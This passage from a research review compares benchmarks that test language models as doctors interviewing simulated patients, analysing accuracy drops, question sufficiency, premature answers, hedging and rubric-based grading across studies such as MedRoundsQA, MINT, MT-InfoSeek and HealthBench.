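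| Results (%), from Mohamed and colleagues | Whole record | Interview | Fall (points) | Relevant questions | Slots covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0 | 41.9 | 30.1 | 97.9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 31.6 | 35.9 | 97.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8 | 26.7 | 39.1 | 96.4 | 25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 98.0 | 30.0 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6 | 35.9 | 24.8 | 90.0 | 37.2 |
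| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 19.8 | 13.4 | 93.2 | 24.0 |

Kimi-K2.5 scored highest on both tests. Phi-4 lost the fewest points, mainly because its score was low to begin with. In relative terms, it lost 40% of its accuracy, about the same as Kimi-K2.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 61%.

These drops are far larger than the one in MediQ, but MediQ compared the interview with the initial information alone, while Mohamed and colleagues compared it with the whole record. They do not report how well a model does from the examination and test findings alone, so their results don't show how much the questions added.

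Hindsight also inflates the whole-record score, because people who write up cases for exams and journals already know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared benchmark-style summaries of hospital cases with accounts limited to what was in the record when the patient arrived. Models were about 13 points more accurate with the summaries. MedRoundsQA's patients answer from the same kind of text, so hindsight probably raises the interview scores too.

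### Relevant questions that miss the important fact

An LLM judge rated about 90% to 99% of the doctor models' questions as relevant, but the models covered only 10% to 37% of the filled slots in the record.

The two figures are compatible because the judge rates each question separately, so a model can ask many sensible questions and still miss the most important one. In one version of a heart failure case, the patient talks vaguely and mentions eating too much salt, and the doctor model follows up with general questions and settles on a digestive problem. Questions about appetite or stomach pain would be reasonable for such a patient, and a judge could pass all of them. The most important question is whether the patient gets breathless when lying flat, which points strongly to heart failure.

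Covering more slots does not solve this. HuatuoGPT covered the most, but Kimi-K2.5 made more correct diagnoses while covering relatively few. Slot coverage gives a patient's alcohol use the same weight as the symptom that determines the diagnosis.

The low coverage probably reflects a real weakness, but the exact percentages look unreliable. GPT-4o covered 10% of the slots in an average of 13.6 turns. For the emphysema record, which has twelve filled slots, 10% would be about one slot, and the patient's answer to "How can I help you today?" should fill that many by itself. In a separate breakdown of 300 cases, GPT-4o and HuatuoGPT asked about only around 1% of the available facts, which is hard to reconcile with their 10% and 37% coverage in the main results. Mohamed and colleagues call the breakdown a lower bound.

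### Longer interviews and better interviewers

Raising the maximum number of interview turns made the questions more relevant, but accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns. Only HuatuoGPT gained much from a higher limit. Clinicians who read 100 failed interviews found repetitive or empty turns in 57% of them and fixation on an early idea in 49%.

Three resident physicians also interviewed the simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. They diagnosed 48% correctly in an average of 7.3 turns, while five models averaged 27% in 12.3 turns. Sixty cases is a small sample, and Kimi-K2.5 was not among the five models, but the gap is large enough to show that a good interviewer can get more information from this patient in fewer turns.

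It also shows why ending an interview before the turn limit is poor evidence of stopping too soon. The models ended between 45% and nearly 100% of their interviews before the 20-turn limit, which the paper treats as a weakness, but the physicians usually stopped even earlier.

### How much of the fall comes from asking badly

Mohamed and colleagues read 943 failed interviews by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash and labeled the errors, allowing more than one label per interview. In 30% the model never asked the few questions the reviewers thought would settle the case. In 40% it hedged or recommended more tests, even after the patient had given enough information. In 13% it gave too broad a diagnosis, and in 9% it gave no diagnosis the judge could use.

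Under the grading rules, a hedged answer such as "appendicitis or gastroenteritis" counts as wrong even if one of the two diagnoses is right. That is defensible, since the model was told to name one diagnosis, but a model that hedges may still have interviewed the patient well.

Another failed case involves a confused 63-year-old smoker whose blood sodium was 110, which is dangerously low. The correct diagnosis was a hormone disorder that makes the body retain water. The doctor model received the sodium result at the start, but it used all 20 turns on symptoms and habits and never gave a diagnosis. Better questions would hardly have helped, because the model overlooked the most important fact it already had.

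*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026) separates the two problems more directly. It also tests each case both at once and by interview, using 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and seven models. In the interview, the doctor model starts with a single sentence and has to request examinations and tests as well as question the patient. Accuracy, counting partly correct diagnoses, was 25 to 37 points lower by interview. GPT-6 Luna fell from 83.9% to 47.4%, and GLM 5.3 Flash, which scored highest by interview, fell from 79.7% to 54.4%.

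The team then gave GLM's interviews to the other models and asked them for a diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own score. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4. Most of the difference between these models therefore came from what they had found out in their own interviews. The transcripts included GLM's written readings of X-rays and other images, so the weaker models also received some help with interpretation.

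Even with GLM's interviews, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 27.6 points lower than with full information. GLM had missed a lot of information, perhaps including results, such as biopsies, that nearly reveal the answer.

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that gathering evidence is the main bottleneck, but the most common error in MedRoundsQA was hedging. Differences in design may explain much of this disagreement. In MedRoundsQA, the model receives the test results at the start, so it has less to find, and it is easier to see when it fails to use them.

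### Newer models

MedRoundsQA included no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model, no Claude model later than Sonnet 4.5 and no Gemini model later than 2.5 Flash. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests some of those models on 333 cases written by clinicians. For each case, the clinician listed the topics that a doctor must ask about, typically four. Claude Opus 5 raised 89.9% of these topics and diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly. GPT-6 Astra raised 88.0% and diagnosed 87.4% correctly. A short list of essential topics is easier to cover than every filled slot in a record, but these models clearly ask about most of the important history.

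Interviewing did not always lower accuracy in that benchmark either. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in the interview than in a single-turn test, while DeepSeek-v4-pro scored 34.5 points lower. However, the single-turn version contained only the details a patient might give on arrival, and the interviewing model could order tests. GPT-5.4's gain may come largely from the tests, so it does not show that an interview beats having the whole record.

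### The same facts from different patients

Because the record stays fixed, Mohamed and colleagues could change how the patient talks without changing the illness. They wrote instructions for six levels of education, three levels of English, three moods and two kinds of job. The education levels range from a patient who cannot read and uses short sentences and folk terms to one who is a doctor or nurse. Describing the same abdominal pain, the patient who cannot read says it has been hurting "for a while now", while the doctor or nurse reports acute pain in the right upper quadrant, rated 7 out of 10.

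Accuracy rose by about 7 to 8 points from the lowest level of education to the highest. Broken English lowered accuracy, and manual workers received fewer correct diagnoses than professionals. Mood had a small effect that varied by model.

If the effect carries over to real patients, people with less education would get worse diagnoses for the same disease. But the instructions changed more than the patients' wording. A patient with elementary schooling typically answers in one to three sentences and a medically trained one in five to eight, so the medically trained patient can reveal more facts per turn. Educated patients may also suggest diagnoses. For example, the sample answer for a patient with a graduate degree ends by asking whether this could be cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The simulator is not given the correct diagnosis, but it could often infer it from the rest of the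 record. Part of the 7 to 8 points may therefore come from the patient's help.

Other simulations have found larger effects. In *VeriSim* (2026), which adds communication problems to the patient's replies, accuracy fell by 15.6 points for Meditron-70B and 22.4 points for the much smaller BioMistral-7B. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) tested a tool that helps people choose an antidepressant. Its top match was correct 47.6% of the time for simulated patients with limited health literacy and 81.9% for proficient ones. The size of the effect depends on the system and on how the simulator portrays a patient who struggles to explain.

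### Checks on the patient and the judge

To choose a patient simulator, Mohamed and colleagues ran 100 conversations with each of three models and counted how often the replies followed the record. DeepSeek-Chat came first or close to first with every doctor model they tried. However, one scoring rule rewarded behavior that the benchmark forbids. Under that rule, the patient was supposed to deny any symptom the record did not mention, as CRAFT-MD's simulator sometimes did. In the actual interviews, the patient is instructed to say "I am not sure about that" instead.

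Changing the patient model made little difference to the final score. With GPT-4o as the doctor model on 100 cases, accuracy was 30% with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient, 31% with GPT-4o and 29% with Claude. This suggests that the size of the fall in accuracy doesn't depend much on the patient model, but the test covered only one doctor model. KlinikeBench tried four patient models with eight doctor models, and the ranking of the doctor models stayed broadly similar, but the leader changed.

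Three resident physicians labeled 300 interviews to test GPT-4o as the judge. The team used 100 of them to refine GPT-4o's grading instructions and the other 200 for the final check, in which GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict about 88% to 90% of the time. An error rate of 10% could reorder models that are a few points apart, but it could not plausibly produce a 30-point fall, especially since the same judge graded both tests.

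All these checks compare models with records or physicians' labels. None compares simulated patients with real people, although an Oxford trial of chatbots had already made that comparison.

### MINT: evidence that arrives unasked

An interview tests both the choice of questions and the decision to stop. MINT, a benchmark from April 2026, removes the need to choose questions. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut 1,035 exam-style cases into short pieces and showed them to eleven models one piece at a time, over an average of about nine turns per case. When the team rejoined the pieces, accuracy was almost the same as with the original text, so the cutting had lost little information.

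Each model received the cases in two versions. In the question-first version, it got the exam question and options at the start, then the case in pieces. After each piece it could wait, answer or change its answer, and it was instructed to wait until it had enough information. In the question-last version, the same pieces arrived in the same order, but the question appeared only at the end.

| Accuracy on the 600 MedQA cases (%), from Fang, Chen and colleagues | Whole case | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question last | Never answered (question first) |
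|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 27.2 |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers when it saw the whole case at once. When it could not answer early, its accuracy barely fell. The model eventually receives every fact whatever it does, so bad questions cannot explain the loss, and the test isolates the decision to commit to an answer.

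It also shows that GPT-5-mini can combine facts that arrive separately, which GPT-4 did less well in CRAFT-MD. However, MINT's pieces are tidy clinical sentences, with no refusals or repeated questions.

The paper reports that models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns, but this headline figure appears to rest on GPT-5-mini alone, and the models differed widely. In cases with nine turns, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5. Med42-v2-70B, a model with medical training, always answered at turn 1, before it had received any facts about the patient.

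The drawback of waiting was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 left about a fifth of the MedQA cases unanswered, even after seeing all the information. The accuracy figures exclude those cases.

Models that answered too soon often recovered. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to a right one in 20.0% of the MedQA cases and spoiled a right one in 1.7%. These figures account exactly for its final score:

76.5 + 20.0 − 1.7 = 94.8

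In other words, it corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and spoiled about 2% of its right ones. Across the commercial models, corrections were 10.6 times as common as spoiled answers. The smallest models lacked this strength. Qwen2.5-3B spoiled 16.0% and corrected only 9.6%, so it did worse with more evidence.

In a real consultation, a wrong first answer would usually end the questioning before it could be corrected. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examined cases in which a model had stopped too early with the wrong diagnosis. Given enough evidence, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, asking more questions would not have been enough on its own.

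Fang, Chen and colleagues also varied when the laboratory results appeared in ten-turn cases. GPT-5-mini answered immediately in 75.0% of cases when the results came at turn 2, 13.9% when they came at turn 5, and 8.3% when they came at turn 10. These percentages fit 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36, so the sample may be small. The paper warns that early laboratory results lead models into errors, but the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's first answers was nearly the same in all three conditions (76.8%, 77.6% and 77.1%, respectively).

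Withholding the question is useful in an experiment but impossible in a clinic, where the doctor knows from the start that the patient wants a diagnosis. Telling the model to hold back is more practical but works only partly. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark that also reveals cases in stages, instructions about abstaining greatly reduced premature diagnoses, but the models then missed many diagnoses they should have made.

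## MT-InfoSeek: checking whether the model gathered enough to answer

A doctor model can answer many MediQ cases correctly before asking any questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often one model does this. The Harvard-led group released the paper in August along with MT-InfoSeek, a set of tests that separately checks whether a model has gathered enough facts and whether its answer is right.

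### How much room MediQ leaves for questions

The model was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Huang and colleagues gave it only the initial information from each case and told it to pick an option without asking questions. Then they repeated the test with the full record.

| Accuracy of Qwen3-30B (%), from Huang and colleagues | Initial information | Full record | Difference (points) |
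|---|---|---|---|
| iCRAFT-MD | 69 | 91 | 22 |
| iMedQA, development cases | 60 | 88 | 28 |
| iMedQA, test cases | 58 | 86 | 28 |

Of every 100 test cases, this model gets 58 right without asking anything and 86 right when given every fact, so an ideal interview would add about 28. If one questioning method closed 50% of that gap and another closed 60%, their scores would differ by 2.8 points, which is not much more than chance variation on 1,273 cases. On iCRAFT-MD, the whole gap is about 31 patients.

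The table shows plain accuracy. Huang and colleagues also ran each case four times and counted those in which the model chose the right option at least twice. The model did so on 74% of iCRAFT-MD and 61% of the iMedQA test cases. This is a lenient standard, since a model guessing at random among four options would pass it 26% of the time.

A model that answers correctly without the facts may still be reasoning well. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined how models succeed when they see only the answer options. Some of their strategies were shallow, but others took skill, such as working out the missing question. A doctor who hears only a patient's age and complaint can often guess well too. But a score earned this way doesn't measure how well a model interviews patients.

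One remedy is to count every guess as wrong. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test that deletes the vignette, adds the option "There is not enough information to answer this question" and accepts only that option. A note in the prompt that this option may be present makes the test easier. The test checks whether a model notices that facts are missing, but not whether the model could find them.

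### Working out which facts are needed

MT-InfoSeek uses problems for which the researchers know exactly which facts settle the answer. The project page by Huang and colleagues has an example about a 35-year-old with pain in the hand. Here is a simplified version, with the last diagnosis invented to complete it:

> If the fingers change color in the cold, the patient has Raynaud's phenomenon, in which cold narrows the blood vessels. If they don't, but a finger clicks or catches when it bends, the patient has trigger finger, a tendon problem. If neither happens, the patient has arthritis.

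Each fact that can differ between patients is a variable. Color change and clicking are two, and smoking could be a third. The diagnosis is the target. At the start, all three diagnoses fit what the model knows, so the problem is underspecified.

A set of variables is sufficient if learning their values leaves only one possible diagnosis, whatever those values are. Color change and clicking together are sufficient, but clicking alone is not, because a patient whose finger clicks might also have fingers that change color, which under these rules means Raynaud's. Adding smoking to the pair would keep the set sufficient but waste a question. A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size, called *k*, which is 2 in this example.

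The same idea can be put in symbols. Let Ω(*F*) be all the possible patients who fit the facts *F* gathered so far, and let *Y*(*ω*) be the diagnosis of patient *ω*. The facts are enough when

*Y*(*ω*) = *Y*(*ω*′) for every *ω* and *ω*′ in Ω(*F*)

The number *k* describes the worst case, and some patients need fewer questions:

| Patient | Color change in the cold | Clicking | Diagnosis | Questions needed |
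|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Either | Raynaud's phenomenon | 1 |
| B | No | Yes | Trigger finger | 2 |
| C | No | No | Arthritis | 2 |

All three patients look the same to the model at first. Huang and colleagues call this group a task family and test models on every patient in it. If arthritis is the most common cause of hand pain, a model that always guesses arthritis gets one patient right and two wrong. A MediQ case has only one patient, so the same guess could earn full marks.

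### Final sufficiency and final accuracy

Once the needed facts are known, each interview can have two scores. Final accuracy records whether the model's answer was right. Final sufficiency records whether the facts gathered by the end determine the answer, regardless of what the model answers. Averaged over many cases, final sufficiency is the *s* in the earlier formula for interactive accuracy. Most benchmarks cannot measure *s*.

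| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Enough facts** | The model found what it needed and used it correctly. | The model found what it needed but reasoned badly or lacked the knowledge to use it. |
| **Not enough facts** | The model guessed well, through clues or luck. Accuracy counts this as a success. | The model guessed badly after stopping too soon or asking about the wrong things. |

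The clearest figures come from logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice. A puzzle's rules might be that Alice is jittery if she is smart, and pleasant if she is both jittery and worried. A model told only that she is smart has to ask about other traits before it can determine whether she is pleasant. There are 600 puzzles, each with one version where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Models could ask one question per turn, usually for up to ten turns.

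| Results on the logic puzzles (%), from Huang and colleagues | Enough facts, *k* = 1 | Right answer, *k* = 1 | Enough facts, *k* = 3 | Right answer, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 99.0 | 85.8 | 93.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium effort | 75.0 | 83.0 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5 | 97.0 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 96.0 | 38.0 | 69.8 |
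| Qwen3-30B | 71.0 | 84.0 | 27.5 | 61.8 |

With three facts missing, Qwen3-30B answered 61.8% of the puzzles correctly but had enough facts in only 27.5%. Even if it got all of those right, it must have answered at least another 34.3% correctly without enough facts. That is at least 47% of the puzzles in which it lacked enough facts, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-20B have almost the same accuracy at *k* = 3, but gpt-oss-20B gathered enough facts 12.5 percentage points more often. Reasoning errors seem to have offset that advantage, since gpt-oss-20B solved only 89.8% of these puzzles when given every fact it needed.

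Final sufficiency does not penalize unnecessary questions, so a model that asked about everything would score perfectly if it had enough turns. In 81.5% of the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 kept asking questions after it had enough facts, and it averaged 4.7 turns where three questions would have been enough.

### Too few facts, the wrong facts and stopping early

In a separate test, models read a logic puzzle and estimated how many facts were missing. They treated a puzzle as complete only 0.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that they can recognize missing information, because the reported results cover only puzzles with one to three missing facts, and a model that always replied that something was missing would do just as well.

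The estimates were poor. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models on average guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. A doctor model with the same tendency would expect to finish after one or two questions when it needed three.

Models also had trouble naming the missing facts in advance. Gemini 3 Flash picked exactly the right pair in 22.0% of puzzles with *k* = 2, and in 34.5% when the prompt specified that it should pick two. Giving GPT-5 the number made no real difference on puzzles with *k* = 3, where it scored 17.5% without the number and 16.5% with it.

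Yet GPT-5 gathered enough facts in 95.5% of those puzzles when it could ask one question at a time. Failing to plan a perfect set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will interview badly, because each reply can guide the next question and a wasted question does little harm if others remain. In puzzles with two or three missing facts, 12 of 14 models gathered enough facts almost as often (within 5 points) when their first question missed but their second found a needed fact as when they started well.

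Premature stopping affected some models more than others. In one experiment on puzzles with *k* = 3, the team rejected any answer given before the model had asked three questions. Final sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. GPT-5-mini went from 85.8% to 88.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The rejections also revealed that more facts were needed, so the Qwen models' gains don't show how they would perform without that warning.

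The interview prompt included a warning that the initial facts were insufficient. Without that warning, Qwen3-4B's final sufficiency on the logic puzzles fell by 14.1 points, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. Weaker models may therefore stop even earlier in ordinary use, where nobody tells them that information is missing.

The program that answered the questions gave truthful replies under the rules, but it chose those that kept the answer open for as long as possible. This made the puzzles harder than many conversations would be. To check the effect, the team repeated its gene-network tests with more helpful replies. In these tests, a model asks which genes are active. For the four models tested, final sufficiency still fell by 25 to 39 points as *k* rose from one to four.

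In Twenty Questions, the team gave the same completed dialogue to several models and asked each to name the hidden object. Some did much better than others, so good questions did not guarantee a right answer. *Hx2Dx* applied the same method to medical interviews.

### ClinGuide-MT: questions from medical guidelines

ClinGuide-MT, the medical part of MT-InfoSeek, has 1,595 tasks, which Huang and colleagues built from 59 decision trees in clinical textbooks and guidelines. A tree starts with a complaint and branches according to symptoms, risk factors, examinations and test results. Each branch ends in a diagnosis, a treatment or another recommendation. The researchers checked every tree against its source, and a clinician reviewed ten samples.

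The tree for pelvic pain begins by separating acute from chronic pain, because that determines which examination should come next. Later steps include a pregnancy test and laparoscopy, a keyhole operation to look inside the abdomen. To make a task, the researchers follow one path to its end and hide the last one to four facts. The doctor model gets the earlier facts, a list of topics it may ask about and a list of possible recommendations, but not the tree itself. In the harder versions, the list of topics also includes irrelevant topics from other trees.

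A patient simulator based on GPT-5-mini compares each question with the facts the model needs. If the question matches a fact, the simulator returns the recorded answer. Otherwise, it replies "Not sure".

Huang and colleagues did not score final sufficiency here. The nearest measure is coverage, the share of the hidden facts that the model asked about. The table shows the results with ten irrelevant topics added.

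| ClinGuide-MT results, from Huang and colleagues | Accuracy, 1 hidden fact | Coverage, 1 hidden fact | Accuracy, 4 hidden facts | Coverage, 4 hidden facts | Average turns, 4 hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 98.7% | 77.5% | 83.6% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 88.1% | 65.6% | 78.9% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.6% | 83.9% | 54.6% | 66.5% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.6% | 61.6% | 33.9% | 53.6% | 3.8 |

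Gemini 3 Flash did best on ClinGuide-MT, although it gathered enough facts in only 40.5% of the hardest logic puzzles, compared with 95.5% for GPT-5. The logic scores are therefore a poor guide to which model would ask the best medical questions. Medical knowledge probably explains much of the reversal, because the logic puzzles state all their rules, while the model has to remember the medical rules ClinGuide-MT relies on.

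When only one fact is hidden, coverage is the share of tasks in which the model asked for it. GPT-5 asked for the hidden fact in 88.1% of tasks but gave the right recommendation in 74.5%. So in at least 13.6% of tasks, it asked the right question and still gave the wrong recommendation, an error that better questions would not have fixed.

When four facts were hidden, GPT-5 asked more than enough questions on average but missed about a fifth of the facts, so the problem was partly which questions it asked. Qwen3-30B averaged fewer than four questions, so it must often have stopped too early to collect all four facts.

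Huang and colleagues checked 200 of the simulator's replies and found clear mismatches in 5% of those to GPT-5 and 9% of those to Qwen3-30B. In one, the model asked about the type of hair loss and the simulator answered with how long it had lasted. If such errors are independent, a 5% rate means about 23% of five-question interviews contain at least one. Many of the errors probably helped the model by giving it a needed fact that it had not quite asked for.

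### Does the order of questions matter?

In a decision tree, each answer determines which question is useful next. Huang and colleagues grouped the interviews by whether the model had asked for every hidden fact and whether it had followed the tree's order. They also ran an open-book version in which the model could read all 59 trees in their original wording. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini when three facts were hidden.

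| GPT-5-mini, from Huang and colleagues | Accuracy without the trees | Interviews | Accuracy with the trees | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts, right order | 82.0% | 61 | 97.9% | 243 |
| All facts, wrong order | 61.7% | 60 | 93.3% | 15 |
| Some facts missing, right order | 52.9% | 210 | 68.9% | 103 |
| Some facts missing, wrong order | 25.8% | 31 | 80.0% | 5 |

Without the trees, models were 20 points less accurate when they asked in the wrong order, even when they had asked for every fact. The paper concludes that the wrong order lowers accuracy. But the models chose the order themselves, so their knowledge of the guideline could explain the difference. A model that knows the guideline will tend to ask in the right order and also know what the answers mean, and the order itself may have little effect. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same facts in different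 orders.

The open-book results partly support this explanation. With the trees available, GPT-5-mini rarely asked in the wrong order, and the gap shrank to less than 5 points when it had every fact. For gpt-oss-20B, a gap of about 12 points remained, but that figure is based on only 27 interviews in which it asked in the wrong order.

Access to the trees had a much larger effect than order. With three hidden facts, GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy rose from 55.7% to 88.4% and Qwen3-30B's from 38.1% to 71.1%. Qwen3-4B, one of the smallest models, rose from 32.2% to 78.4%. GPT-5-mini also asked for all three facts in about 70% of its interviews, up from about a third. Most of its errors without the trees therefore seem to come from not knowing the guideline well enough, which also made its questions worse.

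Huang and colleagues describe this as a favorable test, since the model only had to find the right tree and follow it. Still, it suggests that letting the model read written guidelines during the interview would be a practical improvement for clinics that already use them.

### What the guideline trees leave out

As in MediQ, a test takes one turn, the same as a question, so laparoscopy counts no more than asking how long the pain has lasted. A doctor would put off the operation even if it were the most informative step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

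The simulator also replies only with the recorded value or "Not sure", while a real patient might describe the pain as coming and going, misremember when it began or change the story halfway through. A doctor then has to ask again in different words, and this test hardly measures that skill.

Certainty is perhaps the hardest simplification to remove. Each path ends in a single correct recommendation, so the facts are always enough at some point. In practice, two diseases may remain possible after every reasonable test. The interview would then be incomplete under final sufficiency as defined here, however well the doctor had asked. A version for real patients would need to allow some remaining doubt, perhaps by setting a probability at which it is safe to act. That probability would depend on the disease, since mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is worse than mistaking indigestion for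 a heart attack.

### Deciding, asking or handing over

A doctor model needs another choice besides answering and asking when the facts may never be enough. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) lets models hand a case to a clinician. The study uses 50 cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients. Yang and Wu showed each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its recorded facts, for a total of 200 situations.

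In each one, the model chose to diagnose the patient, ask for another fact or defer to a clinician. The prompt did not reveal how much of the record was still hidden. A model that chose to ask then saw a list of questions that could be answered from the rest of the record. It picked one, received the answer and then had to diagnose or defer.

| First choice (% of 200 situations), from Yang and Wu | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
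|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5 | 65.0 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

At least two of the three models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Some of the disagreement could come from their settings, because GPT ran with reasoning turned off and the others used their defaults. The study cannot show which model chose best, because nobody had labeled the situations in which a clinician should take over.

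Yang and Wu then tested whether Qwen chose useful questions. In 105 cases where Qwen asked for a fact and received one, they compared its diagnoses after that fact with its diagnoses after a fact drawn at random from the same list. Qwen went on to give a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases with the fact it chose and 57.1% with the random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% and 38.1% of all cases, respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. The diagnoses Qwen gave were no more accurate with the chosen facts (64.8% correct, against 66.7% with the random ones), so those facts may have made it more willing to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

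They also gave Qwen a simpler version with only two choices, to diagnose or to abstain. Abstaining ended the case, whereas in MediQ it leads to another question. Qwen diagnosed 52.5% of the situations correctly and 16.0% wrongly. With the options to ask and defer, those figures were 39.0% and 15.0%, so the extra options reduced correct diagnoses by 13.5 percentage points and wrong ones by only 1 point.

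The exception was the complete records, where wrong diagnoses fell from 18% to 4%. But in half of those 50 cases, Qwen asked for more information when none was left, and the case ended without a diagnosis. Some of those requests may still have been sensible, since in the two-choice version Qwen diagnosed 44 of the same 50 patients from their complete records and got nine wrong.

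## HealthBench and MedDialogRubrics: grading questions against checklists

Rubric grading uses a checklist because most medical complaints have no decision tree that specifies which facts a doctor needs. Clinicians or language models list what a good response should contain, such as "asks how long the fever has lasted", and give each item points. An LLM judge then marks each item as met or not. A model can therefore get credit for its questions even if it doesn't reach the right diagnosis.

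Suppose a parent writes: "My three-year-old has a fever. How much acetaminophen should I give her?" The model asks how long the fever has lasted and what the child weighs, but it also suggests a dose straight away. An invented checklist might score the reply like this:

| Item | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how long the fever has lasted | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Asks how much the child weighs | +8 | Yes | +8 |
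| Asks about warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +7 | No | 0 |
| Gives a dose before knowing the child's weight | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The score is the total for all the items met, divided by the total of the positive points:

(5 + 8 − 6) / (5 + 8 + 7) = 7/20 = 35%

If the model had asked its two questions and held back the dose, it would have scored 65%.

### HealthBench: one reply to a stored conversation

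OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own checklist. The 262 physicians who helped develop it came from 60 countries and wrote more than 48,000 checklist items, each worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 grades each item separately, and the score follows the formula above.

Each stored conversation in HealthBench ends with a message from the user, and the model writes one reply. If that reply is a question, nobody answers it. HealthBench can therefore show whether a model detects that facts are missing and what it would ask first, but not whether it can use the answer or stops asking at the right time.

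HealthBench tests question-asking most directly in its context-seeking theme, a group of 594 conversations. The model has to detect that important clinical details are missing and ask for them, according to *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, lists context-seeking among the areas where models kept having difficulty. But *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the leading models did worst on health data tasks, such as summarizing notes.

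Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's medical assistant on HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's 1,000 most difficult conversations. The assistant scored 73% on items about accuracy but 62% on items about context. The context items cover asking clarifying questions as well as other skills, such as adapting advice to the user's country, so 62% is only a rough measure of how well the assistant asks questions.

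### Newer scores and a successor

Overall HealthBench scores are a weak measure of question-asking, because only 12% of the conversations belong to the context-seeking theme. Models could still score much higher on the benchmark. On HealthBench Hard, GPT-5 scored 46%, GPT-5.1 40% and GPT-5.2 42%.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 61.0% and 62.7%, too close to separate reliably. Claude Opus 5 had the best score, 41.5%, on the 119 of these conversations that are also in HealthBench Hard.

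A successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in 2026 and contains 525 conversations between clinicians and AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, OpenAI uses both benchmarks to test ChatGPT's health answers and considers recognizing when more context is needed to be part of a good answer.

### MedDialogRubrics: must-ask points for a whole interview

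*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Ant Group, applies a checklist to a full interview. It includes about 5,000 synthetic patients, created without real medical records. Language models took the symptoms, risk factors and usual course of a disease from guidelines and medical encyclopedias, then wrote a patient record and an opening complaint. Automatic checks rejected cases with contradictions, such as an impossible time course.

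The patient simulator answers from a list of single facts. If a reply contradicts the list, a checking step blocks it and warns the simulator to correct itself. The rate of made-up statements fell from 12.9% with a plain prompt to 7.6% when the simulator had to follow the list, and to 4.9% with the warnings. But when a question asks about something outside the record, the simulator may give any plausible answer that does not contradict the record, so it still invents some facts.

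The must-ask points are the questions that a competent clinician would be expected to ask in that case. Gong and colleagues produced them in stages:

1. A language model proposed a set of points, using the case and related medical guidelines.
2. A second model scored the set for relevance, completeness and repetition, and another check made sure that it covered warning signs.
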